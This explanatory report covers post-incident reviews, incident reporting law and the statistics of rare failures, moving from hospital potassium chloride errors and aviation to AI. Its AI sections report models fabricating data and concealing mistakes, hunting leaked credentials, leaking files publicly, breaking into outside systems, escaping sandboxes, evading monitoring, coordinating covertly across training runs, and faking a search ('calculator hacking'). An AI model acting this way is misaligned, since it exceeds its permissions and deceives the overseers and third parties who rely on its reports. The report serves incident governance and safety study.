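# Reviewing rare AI failures after they happen and choosing targeted safety measures

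## What a post-incident review is for

A post-incident review is a structured inquiry into what went wrong, why it happened and what should change. Aviation authorities, hospitals and nuclear operators have run such reviews for decades. AI developers and governments have recently begun to publish their own.

A post-incident review is most clearly worthwhile after a failure that is both rare and serious. Suppose an AI system works acceptably for nearly everyone but does serious damage in a handful of cases. The developer can restrict the system for everyone, for instance by making the model refuse a whole subject or by switching off a feature. Or the developer can find the conditions that produced the failure and change only those. Restricting everyone is quick and can work even when nobody understands the cause, but it mostly burdens people who were never at risk. The targeted change spares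 those people if the developer has found the right conditions, but the failure may happen again during the search.

Hospitals faced a version of this choice over a cheap and very common drug.

### Potassium chloride on the wards

Hospitals routinely treat dangerously low blood potassium with a slow drip of diluted potassium chloride, but injecting it undiluted can stop the heart. For years manufacturers sold the concentrate in small containers that looked much like those for saline or sterile water, and hospitals kept all of them on the ward.

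The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *High Risk Medication Alert* (2021), which reprints a warning from October 2003, describes the death of a patient who had said that the cannula in her hand was becoming painful. To flush it, a staff member took an ampoule from the medication cupboard that looked like saline but contained potassium chloride. The patient stopped breathing within minutes.

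American regulators first tried to make the drug easier to recognise. According to *Keep close tabs on your KCl* (1998), a report in the hospital trade press, the Food and Drug Administration required black caps and new labels in 1991, after 40 to 50 deaths. Deaths continued at an estimated five to ten a year in the United States. The article summarises 23 reports of actual and potential errors, 20 of which were mix-ups with another drug. In one mix-up, the caps were already off both vials, so cap colour could not distinguish them.

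Some hospitals had already gone further. *Fatal Potassium Error* (Brauer and Rendell-Baker, 1987) describes how Loma Linda University in California responded after a patient died from an injection of the concentrate in place of a diuretic (a drug that makes the body shed water). The hospital's reviewers could think of no situation in which staff would need the concentrate immediately, so they moved every vial to the pharmacy, which then diluted each dose to prescription. Doctors could still order the drug as before.

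National bodies took up the idea about a decade later. The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, devoted its first safety alert to potassium chloride in February 1998 after reviewing ten deaths (Croteau, 2005, *The Joint Commission's Patient Safety Initiatives*). It later required hospitals to remove the drug from patient care units as a condition of accreditation. Britain's National Patient Safety Agency issued its own alert in 2002. Both the American and the Australian alerts quote the physician Lucian Leape, who called removal a "forcing function", meaning "a procedure that makes a certain type of error impossible".

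### The basic terms

An incident is an event in which a system caused harm or crossed a limit set for it. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. The death of the patient with the painful cannula was an incident. The case would have been a near miss if the member of staff had read the label in time and put the ampoule back. For AI, the boundary between the two is unsettled. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reports that the European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" by harm that has occurred, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also includes events that nearly caused harm.

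A contributing factor is a condition without which the event would have been less likely or less harmful. Potassium chloride errors had several, including look-alike packaging, shared cupboards and the habit of giving the drug alongside a particular diuretic, so that a nurse reaching for one might pick up the other. A root cause is a contributing factor whose removal should prevent similar events, and there is often more than one. The Australian alert lists three different errors: taking the wrong ampoule, mentally confusing the two drugs, and mixing an infusion badly. Better labels might help with the first and perhaps the second, but not with the third, where the nurse has the right drug. All three errors depend on ampoules being available on the ward, which the alert identifies as the common root cause.

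A targeted measure acts only on the conditions, users or actions tied to a failure. A broad restriction limits the system for all or most users, whether or not they are at risk. Banning injected potassium would have been a broad restriction, and it would have killed people, since very low potassium is itself fatal. Taking the concentrate off the wards was a targeted measure. But a measure can be narrow for the treatment as a whole and still restrict everyone on a particular ward, so this one may not have felt targeted to a nurse who had diluted ampoules safely for twenty years.

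How narrow it could be also depended on the hospital. Loma Linda removed the concentrate even from its operating rooms and intensive care unit, because its pharmacy prepared infusions around the clock. The British agency let intensive care units keep the concentrate under lock. None of the hospitals that researchers later visited to check on the British alert had a 24-hour pharmacy.

### Did removing the vials work?

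The evidence that hospitals moved the vials is good. Lankshear, Sheldon and colleagues (2005), in *Evaluation of the implementation of the alert issued by the UK National*, report an inspection of 207 clinical areas in 20 hospital trusts in England and Wales, which began a week after the British deadline. The inspectors searched cupboards, trolleys and opened boxes of saline. Of the 125 areas without permission to stock the concentrate, five had it, and only one of those was a general medical ward. However, the trusts had about six weeks' warning of the visit. Also, 19 of the 20 had started cutting back before the alert came out, so it is hard to say how much the alert added.

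The evidence on whether fewer patients died is weaker. In *Glut of medication errors focuses pharmacists on event reporting*, a trade article from late 1998, a Joint Commission official credited the American alert with "a substantial decrease" in potassium chloride cases. The official gave no figures, and less than a year had passed since the alert. Most of the cases came from hospitals that chose to report them. In *Now available*, a notice about its 2023 data, the Joint Commission warns against drawing conclusions about trends from voluntary reports, and its reason also applies to the 1998 cases.

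A better hint comes from June 2021, when the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American organisation that collects reports of drug errors, described a death that *Asking These Questions Can Save a Life!* calls the first accidental fatality of its kind in 14 years. Compared with five to ten deaths a year in the 1990s, that would be a very large fall, even if many cases went unreported. But neither number comes from a systematic count, and labels and ready-mixed products changed over the same period. The errors also haven't stopped everywhere. *Flash sécurité patient*, from France's health authority (HAS), reports ten serious events in the authority's own database despite numerous guidelines, and 150 that the country's medicines agency had registered since 2018. Removal probably saved lives, but we don't know how many.

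The hospital where the 2021 death occurred kept its vials only in the pharmacy, as the rules required. During a resuscitation in intensive care, a pharmacist asked for a vial, someone brought it to the room, and after several misunderstandings a member of the team injected it undiluted. PSNet's *Administration of concentrated potassium chloride for injection during a code* (2021), a summary of the institute's article, notes that the recommendations centred on teamwork and communication. Reviewers call a later event a recurrence if the same contributing factors produce it, even if it looks different from the original. The 2021 death was at least partly a recurrence, because the concentrate again reached the bedside, this time by a route that the storage rule left open.

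Removing the ampoules also shifted some of the risk. British hospitals replaced them with bags of ready-mixed solution, and clinicians had no experience with the stronger solutions, which were less concentrated than the ampoules but could still do harm. A chief pharmacist told Lankshear and colleagues of a fear that the danger was simply moving from the ampoules to the bags. Another pharmacist knew of a consultant who had injected one of the stronger solutions straight into a patient's vein.

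### The steps of a review

A review has six steps: report, assess, explain, choose, build and check. The potassium chloride case went through all of them, though over many years and not always in order.

1. People who saw the failure, or nearly caused it, report it to someone who can act.
2. Reviewers assess how often the failure happens and how bad it is. Five to ten deaths a year across the United States means that most hospitals would never see one, so no single hospital could have judged the danger from its own records.
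3. They explain it, which means finding the contributing factors and working out which of them, if removed, would prevent the next case.
4. Someone chooses how wide the response should be. When a member of the House of Lords asked in 2004 whether the British government would ban potassium chloride in vials resembling those for water, the minister replied, according to Hansard (2004), that the product had to stay available because procedures such as heart bypass surgery need it. (The question had been about the packaging. Ward staff were still complaining about the packaging too.)
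5. Engineers, or in this case pharmacists and manufacturers, build the measure. Removal was workable only if wards had something to use instead, and one British hospital waited three months for its ready-mixed bags. Its assistant chief pharmacist warned that without a steady supply "people will go back".
6. Somebody checks that the measure is in place, that the failure has become rarer and that no new problem has appeared. The Australian alert advised hospitals to do this after about six months, and to ask which areas had kept their ampoules and why.

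Other versions divide the work into more stages. *Team experiences of the root cause analysis process after a sentinel event* (Liepelt, Sundal and Kirchhoff, 2023) describes the eight stages in Norway's hospital guideline. The review team writes its final report, including proposed measures, before anyone decides which measures to adopt. Separating these two stages has some merit, because a team that already knows which remedy management wants may find a cause that fits it.

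### Where the practice comes from

The idea that a review exists to prevent the next accident comes largely from aviation. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on international civil aviation, governs how states investigate air accidents. It makes prevention the sole objective of an investigation and rules out apportioning blame or liability. This is partly for a practical reason: a pilot who expects punishment has reason to keep quiet. Aviation developed confidential reporting to address the same problem.

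Hospitals adopted post-incident reviews later. In the mid-1990s, after a run of widely publicised medical errors, the Joint Commission began to require a root-cause analysis whenever an accredited hospital made a serious error. (Liepelt and colleagues date the method's formal introduction in health care to 1996; a Joint Commission timeline gives 1995.) In *Patient Safety*, testimony to the US Senate, the Commission's president traced the approach to engineering and to quality control in manufacturing (O'Leary, 2003). O'Leary argued that individuals will always make mistakes and should answer for them, but that patients usually come to harm because the surrounding system failed to anticipate the mistake and catch it.

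The older habit of blaming individuals continued. After two women in California died of potassium chloride injections in late 1997, the nurses involved faced a state investigation and possible discipline, while both hospitals quietly removed the drug from most patient areas. The official who reported the "substantial decrease" in 1998 also complained that some managers still responded to an error by firing the director of pharmacy and considering the problem solved.

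Liepelt and colleagues cite several authors who doubt that root-cause analysis reduces repeat events, and one review that found only anecdotal evidence of benefit. Part of the problem is that many hospital reviews end in weak recommendations. Potassium chloride was a favourable case because the remedy was physical and cheap, it required no new skills, and pharmacists had wanted it for years. Lankshear and colleagues warned that later alerts might not go as smoothly.

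### How AI differs

An AI model differs from a ward cupboard in at least three ways that matter to a reviewer.

One difference is scale. Each British trust had to write its own potassium policy and clear its own shelves, and each mistake reached one patient. A single AI model may serve millions of people at once. A failure that occurs once in a million conversations will occur about ten times a day in a service that handles ten million conversations daily, and the developer can change the model for all of those users in one release. A good remedy can therefore reach everyone quickly, but so can an overly broad one, and users can't apply for an exception. Scale also makes incidents harder to count. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether harm spread across many people, or across many deployments of one model, is one incident or several.

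Developers can also often repeat a failed run, whereas a hospital cannot treat the same patient again with a different ampoule. In a replay, a developer with a good record of the run puts the model through the same situation again, perhaps hundreds of times, changing one condition on each set of runs. If the failure disappears when the reviewers withdraw a single permission, they have better evidence about the cause than interviews are likely to give a hospital team. But a model's behaviour varies from run to run, so one clean replay proves little, and a replay is only as faithful as the logs behind it. Sidhu and colleagues point out that companies deploying a model may be unable to monitor some of the material that users supply, and that logging user data raises privacy concerns.

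An AI developer may replace a model within months, sometimes before a slow review has finished. Potassium chloride, by contrast, was the same substance in 2021 as in 1987, and what Loma Linda learned about it still held. A measure fitted to the old model's quirks may do nothing for its successor, or may keep blocking harmless requests long after the flaw that justified it is gone. Findings about the surroundings (what the system had permission to do, who was monitoring it, which warnings went unread) will probably stay useful longer than findings about the model.

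## Getting rare failures reported

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its way into Washington and hit a ridge in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Its crew had taken an ambiguous clearance from air traffic control as permission to go lower. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. They told United, which warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

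A review can't begin until someone reports a failure and the report reaches people who can use it. Reporting matters most for rare failures because they may have only one witness, while common faults eventually show up in complaints. AI developers log much of what their models do, so they depend less on witnesses than an airline did in 1974, but they still need them. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

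People keep quiet about failures because they fear for their job or licence, they are embarrassed, the form is long, or nobody answered their last report. Often they don't think that what happened is worth reporting. The best-known attempt to address these problems is the reporting scheme that American aviation set up after the 1974 crash.

### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, launched a reporting scheme in 1975 and planned to collect the reports itself. Pilots were unwilling to report their own mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. In 1976 the FAA handed collection to NASA, which had expertise in aviation but no power to punish pilots.

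A report goes through the system like this:

1. A pilot, controller, flight attendant, mechanic or dispatcher who has seen or made a mistake fills in a form. Nobody need have come to harm.
2. The form goes to NASA, with the reporter's name and contact details on a detachable strip.
3. NASA's analysts read the report and may telephone the reporter with questions. They then remove identifying details, stamp the strip with the date and send it back without keeping a copy.
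4. If the hazard looks urgent, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it. The anonymous version of the report can go into a public database.
5. If the FAA learns of the violation by some other route and opens a case, the reporter can produce the strip. The FAA may still record a violation, but it waives the fine or suspension.

The waiver applies only if the reporter filed within ten days, the violation was inadvertent, and the FAA has not found another violation by the same person in the previous five years. Accidents and crimes are excluded, and NASA passes those reports on with the names attached. Excluding accidents makes sense because investigators will look into a crash whether or not the pilot reports it, so the FAA gives up penalties mainly for violations it would not otherwise have learned about.

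This makes a report an easy form of insurance. A pilot who strays into the wrong airspace and can't be sure whether anyone noticed has ten days to file one. According to TinyFish's *what the evidence list actually defines*, an essay on incident reporting for AI agents, the system has collected over a million reports without ever exposing a reporter's identity. The incentive also skews the collection towards mistakes that could lose someone a licence, so the reports are better for discovering hazards than for counting them.

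### Just culture

The FAA waived penalties only for inadvertent violations, applying an idea that safety specialists later called just culture. People should be able to report honest mistakes without punishment, but reporting misconduct should not protect them from its consequences. European aviation law, for instance, protects staff whose actions were in keeping with their training and experience, but not in cases of gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts.

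David Marx, an American engineer and lawyer, proposed a widely used version with a middle category. On a hospital ward, a nurse who picks up a look-alike ampoule of potassium chloride has made an error, and the hospital should support the nurse and fix the cupboard. A nurse who has stopped reading labels because the ward is busy and nobody else reads them is showing what Marx calls at-risk behaviour. The hospital should coach that nurse and look at how the ward got into the habit. A nurse who knows the ampoule holds potassium and injects it undiluted to save time has been reckless and should expect discipline.

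For unclear cases, the psychologist James Reason suggested asking whether a colleague with the same training, in the same position, would probably have done the same thing. If so, punishing the person will do little for safety. The test applies easily to AI. An engineer who mistakes a live network for a closed one has made an error, unlike one who knows the network is live and runs the experiment anyway to meet a deadline.

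Someone still has to decide what counts as reckless, and staff will judge the arrangement by who decides. A manager who wants the matter closed will call conduct reckless more readily than a panel of colleagues will.

### How much goes unreported

Staff may also leave failures unreported because they don't recognize them as reportable, and in hospitals this may be a bigger obstacle than fear of punishment. In *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), the inspector general of the US health department compared harm that doctors had found in patients' records with what the hospitals' own reporting systems contained. All the hospitals had such systems, but staff had reported about 14% of the events. Hospital administrators said that staff had not seen 62% of all events as reportable, and that a further 25% were of a kind staff normally reported but had not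 reported this time. Administrators may misjudge what their staff are afraid of, but fear alone probably doesn't explain the 62%.

David Classen and colleagues found an even wider gap in a 2011 *Health Affairs* study. They applied several detection methods to 795 patient records from three large American hospitals. Together the methods detected 393 adverse events, of which the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems had picked up four.

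Aviation can do much better. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the FAA's reporting systems. But these collisions are easy to recognise and are nobody's fault. Much of the harm in hospitals looks like the ordinary course of an illness, and a misbehaving AI agent may look like an agent doing its job. Staff need to know in advance what to report, so a rule's definition of a reportable incident may matter more than its deadline.

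### What the law requires in December 2026

The European Union and three American states have passed rules that require AI developers to report certain incidents. Two of the state laws have yet to take effect.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | In force in December 2026? | Near misses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (most powerful general-purpose models) | Serious incident | Without undue delay | Yes | No |
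| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Serious incident | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, otherwise 15 | Not in practice | No |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Yes | Only certain deception by a model |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same definition as California | 72 hours | From the start of 2027 | As in California |
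| Illinois, SB 315 | Essentially the same definition | 72 hours | From the start of 2027 | As in California |

Article 73 of the EU AI Act sets the precise deadlines, but only for "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in hiring or medical devices. In July 2026 an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's duties for those systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as *The National Law Review* reported that month, so the deadlines apply to almost nothing yet. Article 55 covers developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. It has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later.

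The Act counts an event as a serious incident if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. An agent that breaks into a company's servers and copies files may cause none of these. The Commission has said that cybersecurity breaches count, but this guidance isn't binding, as Fischer and Presta (2026) point out in *AI Goes Off Script*.

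Sidhu and colleagues set out the four branches of California's definition. Two require death or bodily injury, caused either by unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or by the developer losing control of the model. A third requires harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. Only the fourth can apply before anyone is hurt. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. New York planned a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, before it adopted California's wording.

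So none of these laws covers near misses in general, and few actual incidents qualify. When OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, California officials said the event fell below the state's threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI. OpenAI did notify the EU's AI Office. Fischer and Presta report that the Office judged the disclosure insufficient and began an investigation, although it remains unclear whether OpenAI had to report the event. They conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the American definition. Until one does, it makes little difference whether a state allows 72 hours or 15 days for reporting.

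### The federal guidance and the White House demand

In October 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a much wider definition in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. The document sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents with little human supervision. It calls such systems "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI in general.

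It defines a control incident as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits, explicit or implicit, that their operator has set to define the task or maintain human oversight. An incident doesn't have to affect anyone outside the company or involve hacking. An unauthorised payment or an unauthorised message to a stranger can qualify.

"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to act as it did. If an attacker hides instructions in a web page and the agent obeys them, that alone does not make the event a control incident, though it may well be a cybersecurity incident. The agencies treat the two categories as overlapping, since they define cybersecurity incidents by the target (a system or its data) and control incidents by the source (the AI system).

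A control near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of becoming one. Suppose engineers discover that a supposedly sealed test environment had a working internet connection for a week, but no agent used it. No law in the table would require a report. Under the guidance, this would almost certainly be a near-miss, and a report would be useful because another laboratory might have made the same mistake.

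The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. Before an incident, a developer should set criteria and severity scores for incidents and near-misses, rehearse its response, and open a channel for outsiders to report what its agents have done to them. After one, it should coordinate with the affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) adds that the guidance provides channels for sending the three agencies information about incidents and near-misses.

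The White House has used stronger language. On 9 October its new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to repair any harm. A few days later the task force put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for this. As Hoefer describes it, the demand is broader than the guidance because it also covers outside hacks and jailbreaks, in which users write prompts that get around a model's safeguards. But Fischer and Presta note that no federal law clearly requires companies to report breakouts, so for now a developer that stayed silent would mainly risk displeasing the White House.

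### OpenAI's disclosure tracks

With so little required of them, developers have largely written their own rules. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes the procedure that OpenAI announced on 16 September 2026. Any employee may flag a suspected case of misbehaviour by a model. Safety and alignment teams review the case and assign it to one of three tracks. The company will publish cases that are "ready for disclosure" within six business days, and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Cases that need a larger investigation, generally complex ones involving third parties, will take longer. If the reviewers decide against disclosing a case, employees who disagree can take it to senior leadership.

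OpenAI published six cases the same day:

- An unreleased model wrote instructions to itself into the summaries it used to keep track of long tasks, including directions to ignore messages from its developer. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries.
- During training, GPT-5.6 Sol models tried to conceal mistakes and invented missing historical data.
- A model looked for other people's leaked credentials online and tried to use disposable email accounts. When it still couldn't get the company earnings it needed, it made them up.
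- On two occasions, models uploaded task material to public file-hosting sites without asking the user.
- Models in supposedly separate training runs left one another questions and answers in an internal software repository.
- Agents that were working together put a workbook on a public hosting service, although their instructions limited them to local files.

Most of these look like control incidents under the federal definition, which appeared a month later. None, as described, killed or injured anyone, so California's law could have applied only under its deception clause, and only if catastrophic risk had materially increased. The procedure has brought to light cases the law would have missed. OpenAI had published 19 cases by 16 October, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

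The promise is weaker than the six days suggest. The oldest of the first six cases dated from October 2025, eleven months before OpenAI published it. The company may also hold back details for security or legal reasons. Cases involving third parties, who have the most urgent need to know, go on the track with no fixed limit. OpenAI says it may issue an initial notice before it finishes investigating, which would help if it becomes routine.

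After OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, it waited a month to tell the government and then wrote to a general public inbox, Fischer and Presta report. The company later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner instead of finishing its internal investigation first.

### Detecting, reporting and notifying

A complaint that a company "took months to report" a failure can refer to delays in noticing it, telling the authorities or the public, or telling whoever it affected. Two cases that Anthropic disclosed on 9 October 2026 show why it helps to time these steps separately.

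In one case, an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. The practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted that instead. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model did this 20 times, once in May and 19 times in August, and that the department had processed none of the applications when they came to light. If someone had caught the May application and acted on it before August, the model might not have submitted the other 19.

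The other case began on 18 July, when Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders, and the model submitted the form as though it might know something about a killing. Anthropic detected this in late September, according to Hoefer. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October. They then found it in their records. The website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to an investigator.

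The police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the incident. Anthropic notified them 81 days after the false tip, but didn't know about it for about the first nine or ten weeks. It then took one or two weeks to tell the police and two more days to tell the public. California's reporting deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident. If a 72-hour limit counted this way had applied here, it could have shortened the delay by only a week or two. Most of the improvement would have to come from finding such incidents sooner.

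Finding rare failures is difficult even for a company that is looking hard. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into outside systems. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic used an AI agent for this search, partly because it wanted to disclose quickly, and the search missed a set of transcripts. Staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator, and found a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

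So a developer under pressure to publish may publish an incomplete count. That isn't a reason to wait, though, because even an incomplete warning could have helped the people whose systems the models entered.

A notice to the affected party can be much shorter than a full report. It needs to state only what the agent did, when, and to which system. Publishing a report requires more care. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) omits the names of the organisations involved, both at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Before publishing, Anthropic had notified each government agency concerned and briefed the White House.

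### Candour and legal exposure

A frank incident report describes what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer observes that this information is as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to an engineer trying to prevent the next failure. A company's lawyers may therefore prefer a report with very little detail.

Other industries have mostly dealt with this by using some reporting systems to learn from failures and others to hold companies to account. Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine American fields: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and health care. Few systems serve both aims, because the aims conflict. If a regulator fines people for what they report voluntarily, they will stop reporting it. Wei and Heim suggest that a government with both aims may need more than one system.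 The FAA runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of aviation workers and also has enforcement powers.

For AI, the sharpest disagreement is over whether developers should have to report near misses. GovAI's brief recommends requiring it, including for near misses in training, testing and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of serious cases and a trial of "safe harbours", which would shield companies that report early and candidly. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body founded by leading developers, argues that voluntary channels generally suit near misses better, and that broad reporting requirements could discourage companies from sharing early warnings.

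Aviation's record of a million voluntary reports gives the Forum some support. But those reports go to an independent body and the people who file them are protected, and AI has no established equivalent of either. TinyFish compares the aviation scheme with SAFE, a proposed reporting framework for AI agents backed by an alliance of more than 120 organisations. As of August 2026, SAFE's plan was to send reports to the alliance itself, with no formal safe harbour. Without those protections, a voluntary channel leaves each company to decide what the others learn. Mandatory reporting is also hard to enforce, because a regulator can't easily tell when a developer has failed to report an event that only the developer saw. Requiring companies to preserve their logs, as GovAI also recommends, would at least give inspectors records to check.

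IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) proposed a safe harbour to protect developers from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. But the aviation bargain may not work as well for AI companies. A pilot values the waiver because the FAA can suspend a licence. AI companies mostly bear no responsibility when their agents break into other systems, according to Fischer and Presta, partly because the main American computer-crime law requires proof of intent. A regulator that can't impose much of a penalty has little to offer in return for a report. A regulator's waiver also wouldn't stop a private lawsuit unless the legislature kept the reports out of court. Removing names from reports would do little to hide a company's identity when only a handful of developers could have built the model.

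An outside body with no enforcement powers could be especially helpful to individual employees. The aviation system takes reports from pilots rather than airlines. OpenAI lets any employee flag a case, but the final appeal is to the company's own leadership. An engineer who could write in confidence to the outside body would be in a position closer to a pilot's.

Developers and their staff also won't see every failure. Wei and Heim describe how reports of pesticide harm come from farm workers, doctors, poison control centres and laboratories, because no single group sees the whole problem. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) calls for independent reporting on openly available models and agent tools, which people can run without the original developer watching. In October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international reporting pilot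 modelled on aviation. He said that users, too, run into serious failures and near misses that existing rules may not cover (AsiaOne, *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety*, 2026).

But outsiders can report only what they recognise. The Philadelphia police had the false tip filed as spam for almost twelve weeks and had no reason to suspect that an AI model had written it. GovAI's brief calls for more reliable ways to trace an agent's actions back to the agent, which would give the owner of a website or server some idea of whom to contact.

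## Judging how rare and how serious a failure is

*Scoop* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios on 26 September, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes in which AI models had done something an outside evaluator would consider problematic. Models had escaped from sandboxes (sealed test environments), hijacked websites and tried to get around monitoring. Some attempts had failed, some came from tests meant to provoke misbehaviour, and most were not known to have harmed anyone.

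Nobody can fully review every failure, so reviewers first have to sort them, a step that hospitals call triage. Sidhu and colleagues point out that AI developers have no standard way of doing this. The sorting depends mostly on how often a failure happens and how bad it could get.

### Counts without denominators

A count such as "tens of thousands" doesn't show how often something happens unless the total number of runs is known. According to Mills, companies such as Anthropic run hundreds of thousands of tests on their models, or more. Ten thousand episodes would be a rate of 5% in 200,000 runs, but 0.05% in 20 million.

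Public incident databases also have no record of how many times people used AI systems without trouble, and their cases come mostly from volunteers and the press. If the number of cases doubles in a year, the models may have become more dangerous, twice as many people may be using them, or journalists may have become more interested. Wei and Heim add that the databases often lack the details engineers would need to learn from a case.

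Even a developer with complete logs has to choose the right denominator when calculating a failure rate. Anthropic's model submitted a real visa form 20 times, which is negligible as a share of everything the model did that summer. The rate might be high among runs in which the practice form failed to load, and that rate is more useful to anyone trying to prevent the failure from happening again.

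Some developers now publish proper rates. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used an AI grader to look for 20 kinds of misbehaviour in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four OpenAI releases. One was "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. GPT-5.4 did this about 35 times per 100,000 conversations. Such rates need a date because, for the typical category, they varied more during a single release than from one release to the next.

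### The rule of three

Developers often test for a failure and never see it. The rule of three, a simple formula, gives the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with that result.

Suppose a developer runs n independent tests, each with the same probability p of failure. The probability that all of them pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the failure rate at which a clean result would be only 5% likely, set

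(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

and take natural logarithms of both sides:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So np ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n.

If the true rate were higher than 3/n, the tests would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time, so statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound. The true rate may be much lower, or zero.

A million tests without a failure give an upper bound on the failure rate of about three in a million. At that rate, a service with a billion uses a day could still have 3,000 failures a day. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the developer would need three billion tests without a failure. If one of n tests fails, the bound rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n.

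### What breaks the rule

The formula assumes independent tests. A developer who runs 1,000 prompts 1,000 times each has a million results, but they show little about prompts that weren't on the list. For prompts in general, the bound is closer to 3 in 1,000 than 3 in a million.

Rewording a request can greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used a separate model to reword about 300 harmful requests in 25 ordinary ways each. For one request, about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 was about five in a trillion, but it rose to 1.5 in a thousand with the worst of the 25 rewordings.

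Testing each prompt only once can also miss failures. When Angell and colleagues sampled one answer per prompt from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, 1.6% of the prompts produced a harmful answer. After 10,000 answers per prompt, 74% had produced at least one.

The rule also assumes that the grader catches every failure. If the grader catches only half, a clean result gives a bound of 6/n.

The most serious problem is that tests may not resemble real use. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether transcripts came from tests or real users. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from standard tests as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations. A model that can recognise a test may behave differently in it. If it does, even a billion tests without a failure would be weak evidence of how it treats users.

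OpenAI built its test from real conversations. It took conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. When the rate of some misbehaviour later changed by at least half, this method had predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. In the categories where OpenAI could also use its usual set of difficult prompts, the method was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for those prompts.

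Simulation can still badly misestimate how often a failure happens. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 conversations for GPT-5.4, about a twentieth of the real figure, apparently because their test setup differed from the live product. Simulation is also unlikely to catch very rare failures. If a failure happens once in ten million conversations, a simulation of a million has only about a 10% chance of containing at least one case.

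### Forecasting failures too rare to test for

Hydrologists estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of river levels, by looking at how the highest levels are spread out. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, applied the same branch of statistics, extreme value theory, to language models. The method works even if no test has produced a failure, because it measures how close each prompt came:

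1. Take a sample of prompts, say 1,000, and estimate the probability that each one produces the bad behaviour. The researchers either calculated the probability of a particular harmful answer or sampled many answers to the same prompt.
2. Convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small values.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. The points often fall close to a straight line.
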